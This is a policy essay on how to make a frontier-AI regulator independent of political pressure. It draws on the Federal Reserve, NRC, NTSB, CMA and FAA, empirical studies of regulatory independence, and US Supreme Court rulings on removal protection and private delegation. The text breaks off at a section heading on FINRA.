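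These figures assume that everyone serves a full term, but few do. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) calculates that governors since 1936 have served 6.8 years on average. At that rate, seven seats produce about four vacancies in four years (7 × 4 ÷ 6.8), which is twice the scheduled number and enough for a president to appoint a majority. President Biden appointed four new governors in one term, and President Carter appointed six. The replacement for a governor who leaves early serves only the rest of that term, so the timetable doesn't change, but the president still gets an extra appointment.

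### Independence in law and in practice

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built one of the best-known indices of legal independence. He scored regulators from 0 to 1 on 21 questions, such as who can overturn their decisions and where their money comes from. A term of more than eight years scores 1, and a four-year term scores 0.4. He grouped the questions under the head, the board, relations with politicians, finance and organisation, and the regulator's powers. He averaged the answers within each group, then averaged the five results to get the overall score. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reports scores from 0 to 0.83 across 16 European countries, with a median of 0.46.

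Equal weighting keeps the index simple but can hide a serious weakness in a regulator's independence. Dismissal is one of six questions about the head and one of six about the board. If the law forbids dismissal over policy, the regulator scores 0.67 on both. If the government can dismiss its leaders whenever it likes, both scores fall to 0, but the overall score drops by only about 0.04. That probably understates the change when a president gains the power to fire an entire commission.

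The index also measures only what the law provides. Gilardi and Maggetti compared legal independence with independence in day-to-day work at 16 regulators, and found that the law accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in practical independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less independent in practice than on paper. The law can therefore be a poor guide to how independent a regulator is in practice, although a sample of 16 is too small to show that the law makes no difference.

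*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), a larger study, found a clearer link between legal and actual independence among 87 regulators in 17 western European countries. It estimated actual independence from how long chief executives kept their jobs and how often they left within six months of a change of government. Raising legal independence by one standard deviation raised actual independence by about 0.2 on a scale whose own standard deviation was 0.82. An equivalent improvement in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it by about 0.5.

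Hanretty and Koop calculated that Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway, and also give its financial regulator some of the strongest legal protection in Europe, to make that regulator as independent as Germany's. A parliament can rewrite a regulator's statute in a few months, but nobody knows how to improve a country's respect for law that quickly. Their measure would also wrongly count as independent a chief executive who keeps her job by doing whatever ministers want.

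### Five existing bodies

The table compares the legal design of five bodies that people might copy for AI.

| Body | What it decides | Leaders and terms | Legal grounds for dismissal | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | Bank supervision and, with regional bank presidents, interest rates | Seven governors, 14 years | "For cause" | Interest on securities it owns |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Licences for reactors and nuclear materials | Five commissioners, five years | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in the statute | Mostly fees, but Congress sets the budget |
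| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The causes of transport accidents | Five members, five years | Same wording as the NRC | Congress |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), UK | Mergers, competition and consumer cases | Chair, up to five years | Grounds such as incapacity or misbehaviour | Mostly government |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Certificates for aircraft, airlines and pilots | One administrator, five years | None needed | Aviation taxes and general revenue, through Congress |

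The Federal Reserve has the strongest protection. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) attributes the Fed's independence to its own income, long staggered terms, protection from removal and a professional culture. The paper suggests that AI labs give their internal safety teams similar protection from their chief executives.

That protection has been in dispute since August 2025, when Trump told Lisa Cook, a governor appointed by Biden, that he was removing her over allegations of mortgage fraud. She denies the allegations and argues that the real issue was her refusal to give in to pressure over interest rates. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's position would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment", according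 to Sherman, but he added that Trump could try again if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond.

Trump tried again in October. He set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered her to attend a White House hearing on November 5, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). By mid-November the hearing had been rescheduled for December, and Cook had declined to appear. Her lawyers called the process unfair and said the committee had already decided the outcome, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). As of May, Trump had appointed three of the seven governors, so replacing Cook would give him a majority of the board, though not of the 12-member committee that sets interest rates.

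Removal protection doesn't stop the president from applying pressure in other ways. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas over his testimony about a building renovation. Powell called this a pretext for influencing interest rates. He stayed on as a governor after his term as chair ended in May, which kept the president from filling his seat. *Who really controls the Fed board?* (Williams, 2026) suggested that this could lead to a power struggle between Powell and his successor, Kevin Warsh. Trump has been more respectful of Warsh, whom he chose. In July Trump said that he wanted lower rates but would defer to Warsh, even on an increase before the midterm elections (Halaschak, 2026, *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike*).

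The NRC is a closer model for AI, because it decides whether a particular company may build or run a particular reactor. Congress created it in 1974 after deciding that its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, shouldn't both promote nuclear power and regulate it. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, since it promotes American AI exports and houses CAISI. People affected by a proposed reactor licence can ask for a hearing before a board of specialist judges within the NRC, and can later appeal to a federal court.

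In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), without giving a legal cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". A month earlier Trump had ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The dismissal threatens neutrality more than the deadline does, because the deadline applies to every company. After the dismissal, the other commissioners may fear losing their own jobs if they vote against a company the president likes.

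The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it doesn't make safety rules or fine anyone. It began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation. Congress cut those ties in 1974 because the board sometimes had to find fault with the department's regulators. The board publishes its findings, and recipients adopt roughly four in five of its recommendations. Its reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes it less risky for companies to cooperate.

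A similar board for AI could find out why a model helped someone attack a hospital without needing the power to grant or withhold licences. A president would gain less by controlling a board without that power, although he might still want to suppress a report that embarrassed a friend. The NTSB has little power, but Trump still dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

In Britain, a minister can get around an official's protection from removal by persuading the official to resign. Marcus Bokkerink became chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2022 on a five-year term. He stepped down in January 2025, when the Labour government, which wanted "pro-business decisions" from regulators, was dissatisfied with the CMA's plans for economic growth. Ministers temporarily replaced him with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. At the time, the CMA was investigating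 cloud computing, in which Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers.

Independent panels, not Bokkerink, decided the most serious merger cases, and companies could appeal to a specialist tribunal, so the pressure on him affected individual companies less directly. There was an earlier case in 2000, when ministers declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, which the CMA later replaced. Hanretty and Koop quote a press report saying that some people thought he had lost his job for refusing politically inspired demands to investigate industries where there was no evidence of wrongdoing. Others thought he wasn't up to the job.

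The FAA, a common model for licensing AI, is part of the Department of Transportation, and the president can dismiss its administrator, so it isn't independent. But a statute requires it to certify an aircraft that meets published standards, and the administrator can issue the certificate without the transportation secretary's approval. A pilot who loses a licence can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. A company therefore knows roughly what it must prove, and an official who wanted to favour a rival would have to find a technical reason.

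The FAA's most serious failure involved the industry rather than the White House. Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee found in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

The agency is exposed to political pressure too. In September 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX about $633,000, and the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, called for FAA administrator Michael Whitaker to resign. Whitaker left on the day of Trump's inauguration, about 15 months into his five-year term. He might have left anyway, as officials often do when the president changes, but his term came without removal protection, so it couldn't have kept him in office if the president wanted him out.

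### Evidence that independence works

Most of the evidence comes from central banks, where economists can compare independence with inflation. Politicians have a reason to want low interest rates before an election even if prices rise afterwards. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment.

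Later tests were less consistent. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little once they accounted for other differences, such as openness to trade and past inflation. In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 earlier studies and found that independence lowered inflation, even after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. But in another study that year, they estimated the effect separately for each of more than 100 countries and found none in most of them. In 2020 Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation, especially in democracies.

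Public fear of inflation could explain some of this. After the hyperinflation of 1923, many Germans feared inflation so much that they might have elected careful governments even without an independent central bank. That fear could have produced both the independent bank and the low inflation.

In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel studied how political pressure on one central bank changed over time, rather than comparing countries. He used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. President Nixon had 160 and President Clinton had six. Because most contacts are harmless, Drechsel separated pressure from ordinary business by using the well-documented episode in which Nixon pressed the Fed chair, Arthur Burns, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. He estimated that half as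 much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, would raise prices by about 7 or 8 per cent over the following decade, with no lasting benefit to economic activity.

Burns had much the same legal protection as the chairs who served under Clinton, so statutes alone can't explain the difference in pressure. The estimate depends heavily on one episode, and oil prices and the end of the gold standard also pushed up inflation in the 1970s. Still, Drechsel's results are harder to dismiss as reverse causation than a comparison of Germany and Spain.

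Central banks are a poor comparison for AI in one respect, because an interest rate applies to everyone, whereas a decision to withhold a model affects one company. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman published a more relevant study in 2006, on telephone companies in 15 European Union countries between 1997 and 2003. New companies had to pay the former state monopoly to connect their calls, at a price that a regulator controlled. The price tended to be higher where the government still owned a large part of the former monopoly, which suggests regulators were favouring the government's own company. The effect was smaller where the regulator was more independent.

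In another 2006 study, John Cubbin and Jon Stern examined electricity in 28 developing countries between 1980 and 2001. They checked whether each country had a regulatory law and a regulator that was outside the ministry, funded by licence fees, and free to pay its staff more than ordinary civil servants. Countries with more of these features built more generating capacity per person. The benefit grew for at least ten years, perhaps because investors wanted to see how the regulator behaved before trusting it. A new AI regulator would also have no record for investors to judge.

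These findings support independence as a protection against favouritism and broken promises, but they provide little evidence about whether it would make AI safer. Governments seem to value it more for attracting investment than for safety. According to the OECD, 87 per cent of energy regulators in OECD countries are legally independent, and Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators of food, medicines and the environment tend to be less independent than those of energy and telephones. Frontier labs, like power companies, need credible promises from government, but the reason for regulating them is closer to the reason for regulating medicines.

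### Drift, capture and accountability

An independent regulator may gradually pursue aims that the legislature didn't give it, which political scientists call drift. Critics accuse the NRC of becoming so worried about accidents that it neglected the benefits of nuclear power. In his May 2025 order on the NRC, Trump complained that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. High construction costs, slow growth in electricity demand and public fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also discouraged new reactors, so the NRC is only partly to blame. But an AI regulator would also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public would hear about a dangerous model it approved, while few people would know which useful model it wrongly delayed.

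Independence from politicians may also leave a regulator closer to the industry, especially if the industry funds it. Gilardi's index gives a regulator its highest mark for funding when the money comes from outside the government. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, cites a 2022 estimate that company fees funded 65 per cent of the Food and Drug Administration's work. The agency negotiates the fees with companies every five years and reports to them on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. The institute thinks this arrangement weakens the agency by making it answerable to the companies it reviews.

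Congress could reduce the problem by fixing the fees in law and requiring companies to pay them whatever the regulator decides. Staff careers are harder to separate from the industry. The OECD found that over half of regulators placed no restrictions on where professional staff worked before or after their time at the regulator. Barring staff from joining a frontier lab for two years after they leave would help, but it might put off the few people who can evaluate frontier models. If the industry did capture a commission, long terms and protection from removal would make the commissioners harder to replace.

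In a February 2025 order, Trump objected that independent agencies wield power "without sufficient accountability to the President", whom voters elect. The objection has some merit. In 2021 the Federal Reserve expected the rise in inflation to be temporary, but inflation reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022, and voters couldn't remove the Fed's governors.

Congress can hold an independent body to account by setting its aims, requiring reports and changing the law if it performs badly. This works better when success is easy to measure. The Federal Reserve has a 2 per cent inflation target, and anyone can check whether inflation is on target. An AI regulator would have no comparable number, since a year without a disaster might mean that it had done well, been too strict or been lucky. It would therefore need to publish more about individual decisions than a central bank does. Congress could also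 ask outside experts to re-examine a sample of its decisions, including refusals.

### How independent the AI bodies are

None of the main government bodies that evaluate frontier models has the kind of independence the Federal Reserve has. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and answers to the commerce secretary. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statute of its own and tests models with the labs' cooperation. It can pay researchers more than most civil servants earn and has published detailed evaluations, so it has expertise, but it lacks legal independence. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its focus towards crime and national security without having to ask Parliament.

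Britain's institute has no power to block a model, so it is less useful to a minister who wants to punish a company. If Parliament gave it that power and changed nothing else, the minister could use the institute to block the company's models.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers but is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. That protects the office from a French minister who wants leniency for a French lab, but not from the Commission's own priorities, which include attracting investment in AI and negotiating trade with the United States.

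European labs have other protections. The Commission enforces a published law, and it must hear a company before fining it and defend the decision in the EU's courts if the company challenges it. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. A lab facing the office therefore has most elements of a fair process, even though the officials deciding its case work for politicians. In China, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration decides whether the public can use a chatbot and answers to a commission of the Communist Party.

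*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, proposes a more independent body for the United States. The plan would take the government's AI institute out of the Commerce Department and give it power to license frontier developers. Commissioners would serve staggered terms, neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one, and fees from the companies would fund the institute. ControlAI calls the Food and Drug Administration's fees a "proven approach" but overlooks the AI Now Institute's concern about them. The group also accepts that Congress might reasonably leave the institute in Commerce.

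Its proposal doesn't mention protection from removal. Without that protection, a president could dismiss commissioners he disliked without waiting for their staggered terms to end. Congress could write the protection into law, but after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling a president might not have to obey it.

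## What the US Constitution now allows

Until June 2026, Congress could set up a commission to regulate an industry and forbid the president to dismiss its members without a stated cause. The Supreme Court then ruled that the Constitution doesn't allow this restriction for the Federal Trade Commission, and the ruling probably covers most other commissions that enforce federal law. Congress could try to avoid the ruling by giving the work to a private body, but the Constitution also limits how much legal power a private body may hold.

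The text of the Constitution settles little of this. Article II gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". It sets out how officials are appointed, but the only way it mentions to remove them is impeachment by Congress. The Supreme Court has had to infer the rest, and it has changed its mind more than once.

### Humphrey's Executor and its decline

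President Wilson fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which a statute required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court sided with the president. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that a president can't carry out the laws alone and must be able to remove the people who do it for him.

Nine years later the Court unanimously ruled against a president in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). William Humphrey was a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair business practices. Commissioners served seven-year terms, and a statute allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to his New Deal and fired Humphrey two years into his term without alleging any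 of these grounds. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

The Court had to explain why a commissioner differed from a postmaster. It said that the FTC's work was partly legislative, because the agency filled in the details of a vague law and wrote reports for Congress, and partly judicial, because the agency heard charges against companies. The Court concluded that officials who did such work could be independent of the president. Congress later created dozens of commissions on this model.

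The Court's explanation in *Humphrey's Executor*, that the FTC did not exercise executive power, was never very convincing, since investigating companies and charging them with offences looks a lot like enforcing the law. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court admitted that it would now call the FTC's powers executive, at least to some degree. But it also upheld removal protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, so *Humphrey's Executor* seemed safe.

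*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) limited how far Congress can protect officials from removal. The board supervises the accountants who audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and both sides assumed that the president could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause. A president who was unhappy with the board therefore could not remove its members or the commissioners who supervised them. The Court ruled by five votes to four that these two layers of protection were unconstitutional. It left the board in place but allowed the SEC to dismiss the board's members at will.

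In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), another five-to-four decision, the Court struck down removal protection for the single director of an agency. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by putting several people in charge. So when senators were designing an AI regulator in 2023, a commission with several members looked like the safe choice.

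### Trump v. Slaughter

President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025, he fired her and the other Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their continued service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities" and did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

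On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the framers had considered an executive council but chose a single president so that voters would know whom to blame. He argued that officials who carry out the laws use the president's power and have to answer to him, and that voters can't hold the president responsible for what these officials do if he can't dismiss them. Roberts also relied on the First Congress, which set up the first government departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could dismiss the officials who led them.

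He then noted that the FTC makes rules that bind companies, decides cases against them in its own proceedings, and sues them in federal court. All of this is executive power, so the president may fire the commissioners for any reason. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts rejected the idea that independent agencies are free from politics. He argued that shielding an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence over it, citing *Presidential Administration* by Kagan, who joined the dissent.

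Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in that dissent that the Constitution's silence leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had been creating protected commissions together since 1887. In her reading, the First Congress debated whether the president could remove officials at all, but never decided whether Congress could limit that power. She added that presidents had plenty of other influence over the FTC, since they choose its chair and help set its budget, and that its priorities had plainly shifted from one administration to the next. Removal protection made it harder for a president to use an agency to punish his enemies or reward his friends.

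Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of this concern. He pointed out that a company the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by one agency, but might not survive if a second agency then issued a hostile rule and prosecutors charged the company under a third agency's rules. He wants the courts to stop Congress from giving agencies so much power to make law and judge disputes.

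The majority's argument about accountability is stronger for general policy than for decisions about one company, because few voters notice those decisions. But Roberts did not make that distinction, and five other Justices agreed with him, so anyone drafting an AI law has to treat the matter as settled for now.

The ruling also makes it risky for Congress to give new powers to an independent commission. When the Court finds a removal clause unconstitutional, it has usually struck out that clause and left the agency with all its powers. Suppose Congress creates a commission that can block AI models and protects its members from removal, and a court later strikes out the protection. The president would then control a licensing power that Congress might never have given him. To take it back, Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses, because a president who liked the power could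 veto the repeal. Congress could avoid this by adding a clause that ends the power to block models if a court strikes out the protection.

### Why the Federal Reserve keeps its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled for Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, holding in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that her removal protection is constitutional. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

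Roberts based the exception on history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 that influenced the money supply but were not under the president's control. At the second bank, the president appointed only five of the 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even the suspicion of political interference would damage a bank's credit. The Federal Reserve does a similar job in a much larger economy, so Roberts concluded that it could have similar independence.

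This reason is narrow, and Justices on both sides found it unsatisfying. Sotomayor asked why the founders' wisdom about political interference should apply only to money. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the *Slaughter* majority, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

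The Court didn't decide whether Trump may dismiss Cook. It also left the meaning of "cause" mostly open, saying only that the threshold is substantial and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The notice Trump owed Cook had to explain the evidence, which a social media post saying "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not do. Her reply could be in writing, and Roberts quoted the Denver paving case, *Londoner*, for the principle that even a brief argument can be enough. The rescheduled hearing is due on December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

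The Federal Reserve is now the only major regulator whose leaders clearly have this protection, so Congress might want to put AI oversight there. But Roberts wrote in a footnote that the Court's ruling did not suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". *SCOTUS*, by the law firm Jones Day, reads the footnote as barring such powers, which goes a little too far, because the Court declined to approve them but did not forbid them.

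In practice, the footnote still blocks the idea of having the Federal Reserve license AI models. The exception depends on the history of central banking, which has nothing to do with deciding whether a model is too good at hacking. A lab that lost a licence would immediately sue, arguing that the governors who refused it were unlawfully protected from removal. Justice Barrett has already asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's existing powers are close enough to monetary policy. Congress would be risking the central bank's independence for an AI regulator that probably wouldn't be independent anyway.

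### The commission that Congress can no longer protect

The best-known proposal for an independent AI regulator came from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, in September 2023. Their one-page framework called for an "independent oversight body" to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. Wilf-Townsend notes that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year.

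*Slaughter* doesn't stop Congress from creating this body or giving it these powers, though the First Amendment may limit licensing. But a body that grants and refuses licences is enforcing the law against private companies. The president could therefore dismiss its leaders whenever he disagreed with them, so it would be independent in little more than its place on the organisation chart. The same would apply to any body modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Sotomayor listed among the agencies likely to lose their protection from at-will dismissal.

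### What Congress and the states can still do

Congress can still give officials fixed terms, but a term without removal protection gives them little security. In *Cook*, Roberts described such a term as limiting how long an official can serve without guaranteeing any minimum time in office. The president can remove the official at any time, but he needs the Senate to confirm a permanent successor, which somewhat deters removal when the Senate is hostile.

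Voting rules may limit the president more. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to block a model. The president's party can't punish a lab by blocking its model on its own. If the president fires the two members from the other party, the remaining three can't block any model.

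A president can still paralyse the commission. That would stop every launch if labs need the commission's approval before they release a model, or let every model through, including dangerous ones, if labs may go ahead unless it objects. This is a realistic risk, since the FTC was down to two members by the time of the *Slaughter* ruling. Congress would have to decide which failure it preferred, and might give a court the power to issue temporary orders while the commission can't act.

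Officials below the top level may also keep some protection from dismissal. The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, who answer directly to the president, from inferior officers, who have a supervisor below him. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court let Congress protect a naval engineer from dismissal, and *Slaughter* doesn't mention overruling that case. Congress might therefore be able to create a chief model evaluator whom the commerce secretary appoints and can dismiss only for misconduct. She would have the best chance of keeping her protection if she only reported test results and the secretary decided whether to block a model, because a court would be more likely to see her as a policymaker if she could block models herself.

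Even the modest version is uncertain. At the hearing in *Slaughter*, the government's lawyer didn't deny that his argument could extend to lower officials. The Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger called some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and thought it could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Officials who judge disputes are in a somewhat better position, because Roberts expressly left open whether Congress can protect from removal the judges of specialised courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. A similar court could hear appeals from labs whose models the government had blocked. But the Court also says that agencies use executive power when they decide cases, and Sotomayor couldn't see why the judges of specialised courts should be different.

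The regular federal courts are safer. Their judges serve for life, and no president can remove them. Congress could require the government to defend any order against a model before a judge within, say, ten days. Judges already handle classified applications quickly at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps in national security cases. Courts can't run a testing programme, though, and would need expert advice to judge the results of one.

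Congress can also create an independent body that has no power over anyone. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up agencies to help with its own work, and that many organisations it has chartered, such as the Boy Scouts, exercise no government power. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is a useful model. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. A similar office could examine frontier models and publish its findings. It couldn't stop a release, but the public could compare those findings with the claims of officials and labs. Its main difficulty would be getting access to secret evidence, most of which the executive controls.

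The federal rule on removal doesn't apply to state governments, where state constitutions determine who can dismiss officials. California's utilities commissioners serve six-year terms, and the governor can't remove them. Only the legislature can, by a two-thirds vote and for reasons such as incompetence or corruption. California could set up a similar commission for AI without federal approval. But the commission would have little access to federal intelligence, and Congress could override its decisions by passing a law.

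### Officers and private people

The president cannot fire the head of a private organisation, so Congress might try to recover some independence by giving part of the job to a private body. Two constitutional rules limit this.

The Appointments Clause governs who may appoint "Officers of the United States". The president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress can give the power to appoint inferior officers to the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments. The Supreme Court treats someone as an officer if they hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority under federal law. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), it held that the SEC's in-house judges were officers, so SEC staff could not appoint them.

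If the people who run a private regulator count as officers of the United States, the Appointments Clause bars its member companies from choosing its board. Having a government agency review the board's decisions may not help, because the clause governs how officers are appointed, regardless of how well they behave or who supervises them.

The other rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, forbids Congress to hand government power to private parties without adequate supervision. It comes mainly from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of the miners, set binding working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people with the power competed with the people they controlled. Today's equivalent would be a law that let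 the three largest AI labs write binding safety rules for all the others.

Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this law because the producers worked under the commission's authority. Since then, the rule has roughly been that a private body may help as long as a public body makes the decisions.

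Two recent cases show how courts apply it. *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage, to stop certain practices, then accused it of ignoring the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Brokers generally can't do business with the public unless they belong to FINRA, so expulsion would probably have closed the firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

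The D.C. Circuit held that FINRA could continue its proceeding but couldn't expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, based on what Alpine was likely to prove, and covered only expulsion. The court did not rule that FINRA was unconstitutional. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding.

The reasoning fits AI well, because a lab has little time to earn back the cost of a model. If a private body could order the lab to withdraw a model at once, a government review three months later would come too late to help. The private body would probably have to recommend the withdrawal and wait for an official to order it.

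*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was more favorable to private bodies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that pays for telephone and internet service in poor and rural areas. Telephone companies contribute to the fund, and a private non-profit company estimates how much it will need each quarter. A conservative group argued that the non-profit was in effect setting a tax. The Court disagreed, 6–3. Kagan wrote that the non-profit only advises the FCC, which makes the decision. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that she doubted whether the private nondelegation doctrine should exist as a separate rule.

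Testing an AI model involves much more judgement than the arithmetic the company did in that case, and investigating or punishing a lab would be a bigger step still. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a private body that polices horse racing may enforce federal rules. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2024 that it may not, while the Sixth and Eighth upheld the arrangement. The Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, without saying which was right.

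### Would a FINRA for AI be constitutional?

By the summer of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Senator Dave McCormick and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favoured a body like FINRA for frontier models. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, replied that the Constitution forbids such a body. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and so can't be copied.

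Morgan relies on the Appointments Clause. He argues that FINRA exercises real executive authority when it examines brokers, enforces federal securities law and writes rules for the industry, and that only properly appointed officers may use such authority. FINRA has no such officers. He says the clause is meant to prevent two dangers. If Congress controlled the president's helpers, they could defy him, and if the president could choose them all without the Senate, an incompetent or dishonest president could fill the government with people like himself. The president doesn't choose the members of a private board, and the Senate doesn't approve them. The foundation has made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

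The best reply is that FINRA's staff don't hold public office. Appeals courts have upheld this kind of broker regulation since the 1950s because the SEC approves the rules and can overturn the penalties. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Supreme Court contrasted the accounting board, whose members the government appoints, with the private organisations that regulate brokers, and treated only the board's members as officers. On this view, a properly appointed SEC commissioner is responsible for whatever FINRA does with the force of law.

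Morgan can answer that FINRA's examiners put pressure on firms every day, long before any commissioner reviews a case. *Slaughter* also supports him, since the Court said that applying a law to private parties is always an exercise of executive power. But no Supreme Court decision has extended the Appointments Clause to private regulators like FINRA, so his claim that there "can't be a FINRA for AI" is a prediction about how the law will develop. His argument is strongest where a private body punishes companies, and weakest where it only tests models or drafts standards for an official to approve.

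Unlike the accounting board, FINRA grew out of a private group, an association of brokers that registered with the SEC in 1939. If Congress created an AI body and let officials choose its board, a court would probably treat it as a government agency with a private name. It would be safer for the labs to found the organisation themselves and then apply to an agency for recognition.

Wilf-Townsend accepts that a private body can't be fully independent and doesn't think it should be. He wants it to be a partial buffer, with a federal agency above it. The constitutional cases also support federal oversight, but they weaken the buffer. A private body's decisions are easier to defend in court the more they depend on an official's approval, and after *Slaughter* the president can fire that official.

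Suppose the body tests a model and finds it safe, but the commerce secretary doesn't want to approve it because the president is angry with the lab. Although Congress can't protect her from the president, it can require her to decide within two weeks, publish her reasons if she departs from the test results, and defend them before a judge if the lab objects.

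## An industry-funded body under government supervision

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for the industry's companies under a government supervisor. The president can't dismiss its board, so the idea became more attractive after *Slaughter* to people who want some distance between the White House and decisions about AI models. Most of them propose copying FINRA, the SRO for US stockbrokers.

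### How FINRA works

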